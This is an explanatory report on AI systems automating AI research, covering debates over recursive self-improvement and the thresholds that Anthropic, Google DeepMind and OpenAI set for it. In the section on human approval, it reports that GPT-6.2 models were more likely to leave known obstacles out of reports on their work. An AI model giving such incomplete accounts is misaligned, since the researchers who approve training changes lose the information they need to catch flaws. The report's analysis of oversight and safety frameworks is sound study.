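The most obvious reason for doubt is that similar work has gone on for years without disaster, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). People have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, and experiments in having models improve other models have brought minor gains rather than big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied in the same article that the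 process gets faster as AI does more of it. The sharp rise in Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research suggests that past experience may be a poor guide, but it does not show that a catastrophe is under way.

Current loops are also narrow, which makes some of the fears less plausible. AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic could not have given Gemini a new goal, because it changed only the order of the arithmetic. The inheritance argument applies mainly to AI systems that write training data, grade answers or change how a model learns, so the danger depends more on the kind of work an AI system does than on the amount.

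The loops are slow as well, and people approve the important steps. The slow pace gives people time to find a flaw but does not prevent it from passing to a successor. Human approval is a stronger protection if people have the information they need. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A researcher who approves a training change based on such a report may not know the main reason to reject it.

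The doubt about staged experiments is harder to answer, because researchers chose the owl, the poisoned benchmark and the list of options for the successor. Such tests can establish that a mechanism exists, and it is sensible to look for one before it does damage. But they can't measure how often it would operate in a real laboratory. To learn that, developers would have to look for inherited flaws in their own successive models and publish what they find.

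### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of automated AI research that call for extra precautions. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and released version 3.3 in May 2026. The policy's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

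Under an older threshold, if a model could fully automate entry-level research work, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3 of the policy, released that month, centres on public safety goals and on reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic says it may also pause development when the policy does not require it.

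Anthropic is close to the current threshold and may have reached it. If the pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimates, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic does not appear to have declared that it has crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets two levels for models that could speed up AI development. A model reaches the first when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. At either level, the framework calls for stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use. In November 2025, the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

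OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The signs of this would be a superhuman research agent, or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

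The High level requires stronger security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In November 2026, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. Astra is the first model at the High level that OpenAI has released externally.

The gap between the two levels is wide. At five times the 2024 pace, a three-month wait to confirm the slower of the two Critical signs would bring 15 months' worth of progress. Anthropic could pass its threshold, a doubling of the pace, and still be far from OpenAI's fivefold mark.

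OpenAI also decides for itself when a model has reached either level. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked danger that outside evaluators did not assess for GPT-5.5. It calls for independent bodies to make the decision, because the company has a large commercial interest in continuing. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outside assessment is possible, though Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

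OpenAI's handling of its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, gives some idea of what a halt might involve. OpenAI restarted the paused training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It released GPT-6 Astra the following week. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any run of this kind, and said the company was still working on the framework for doing so.
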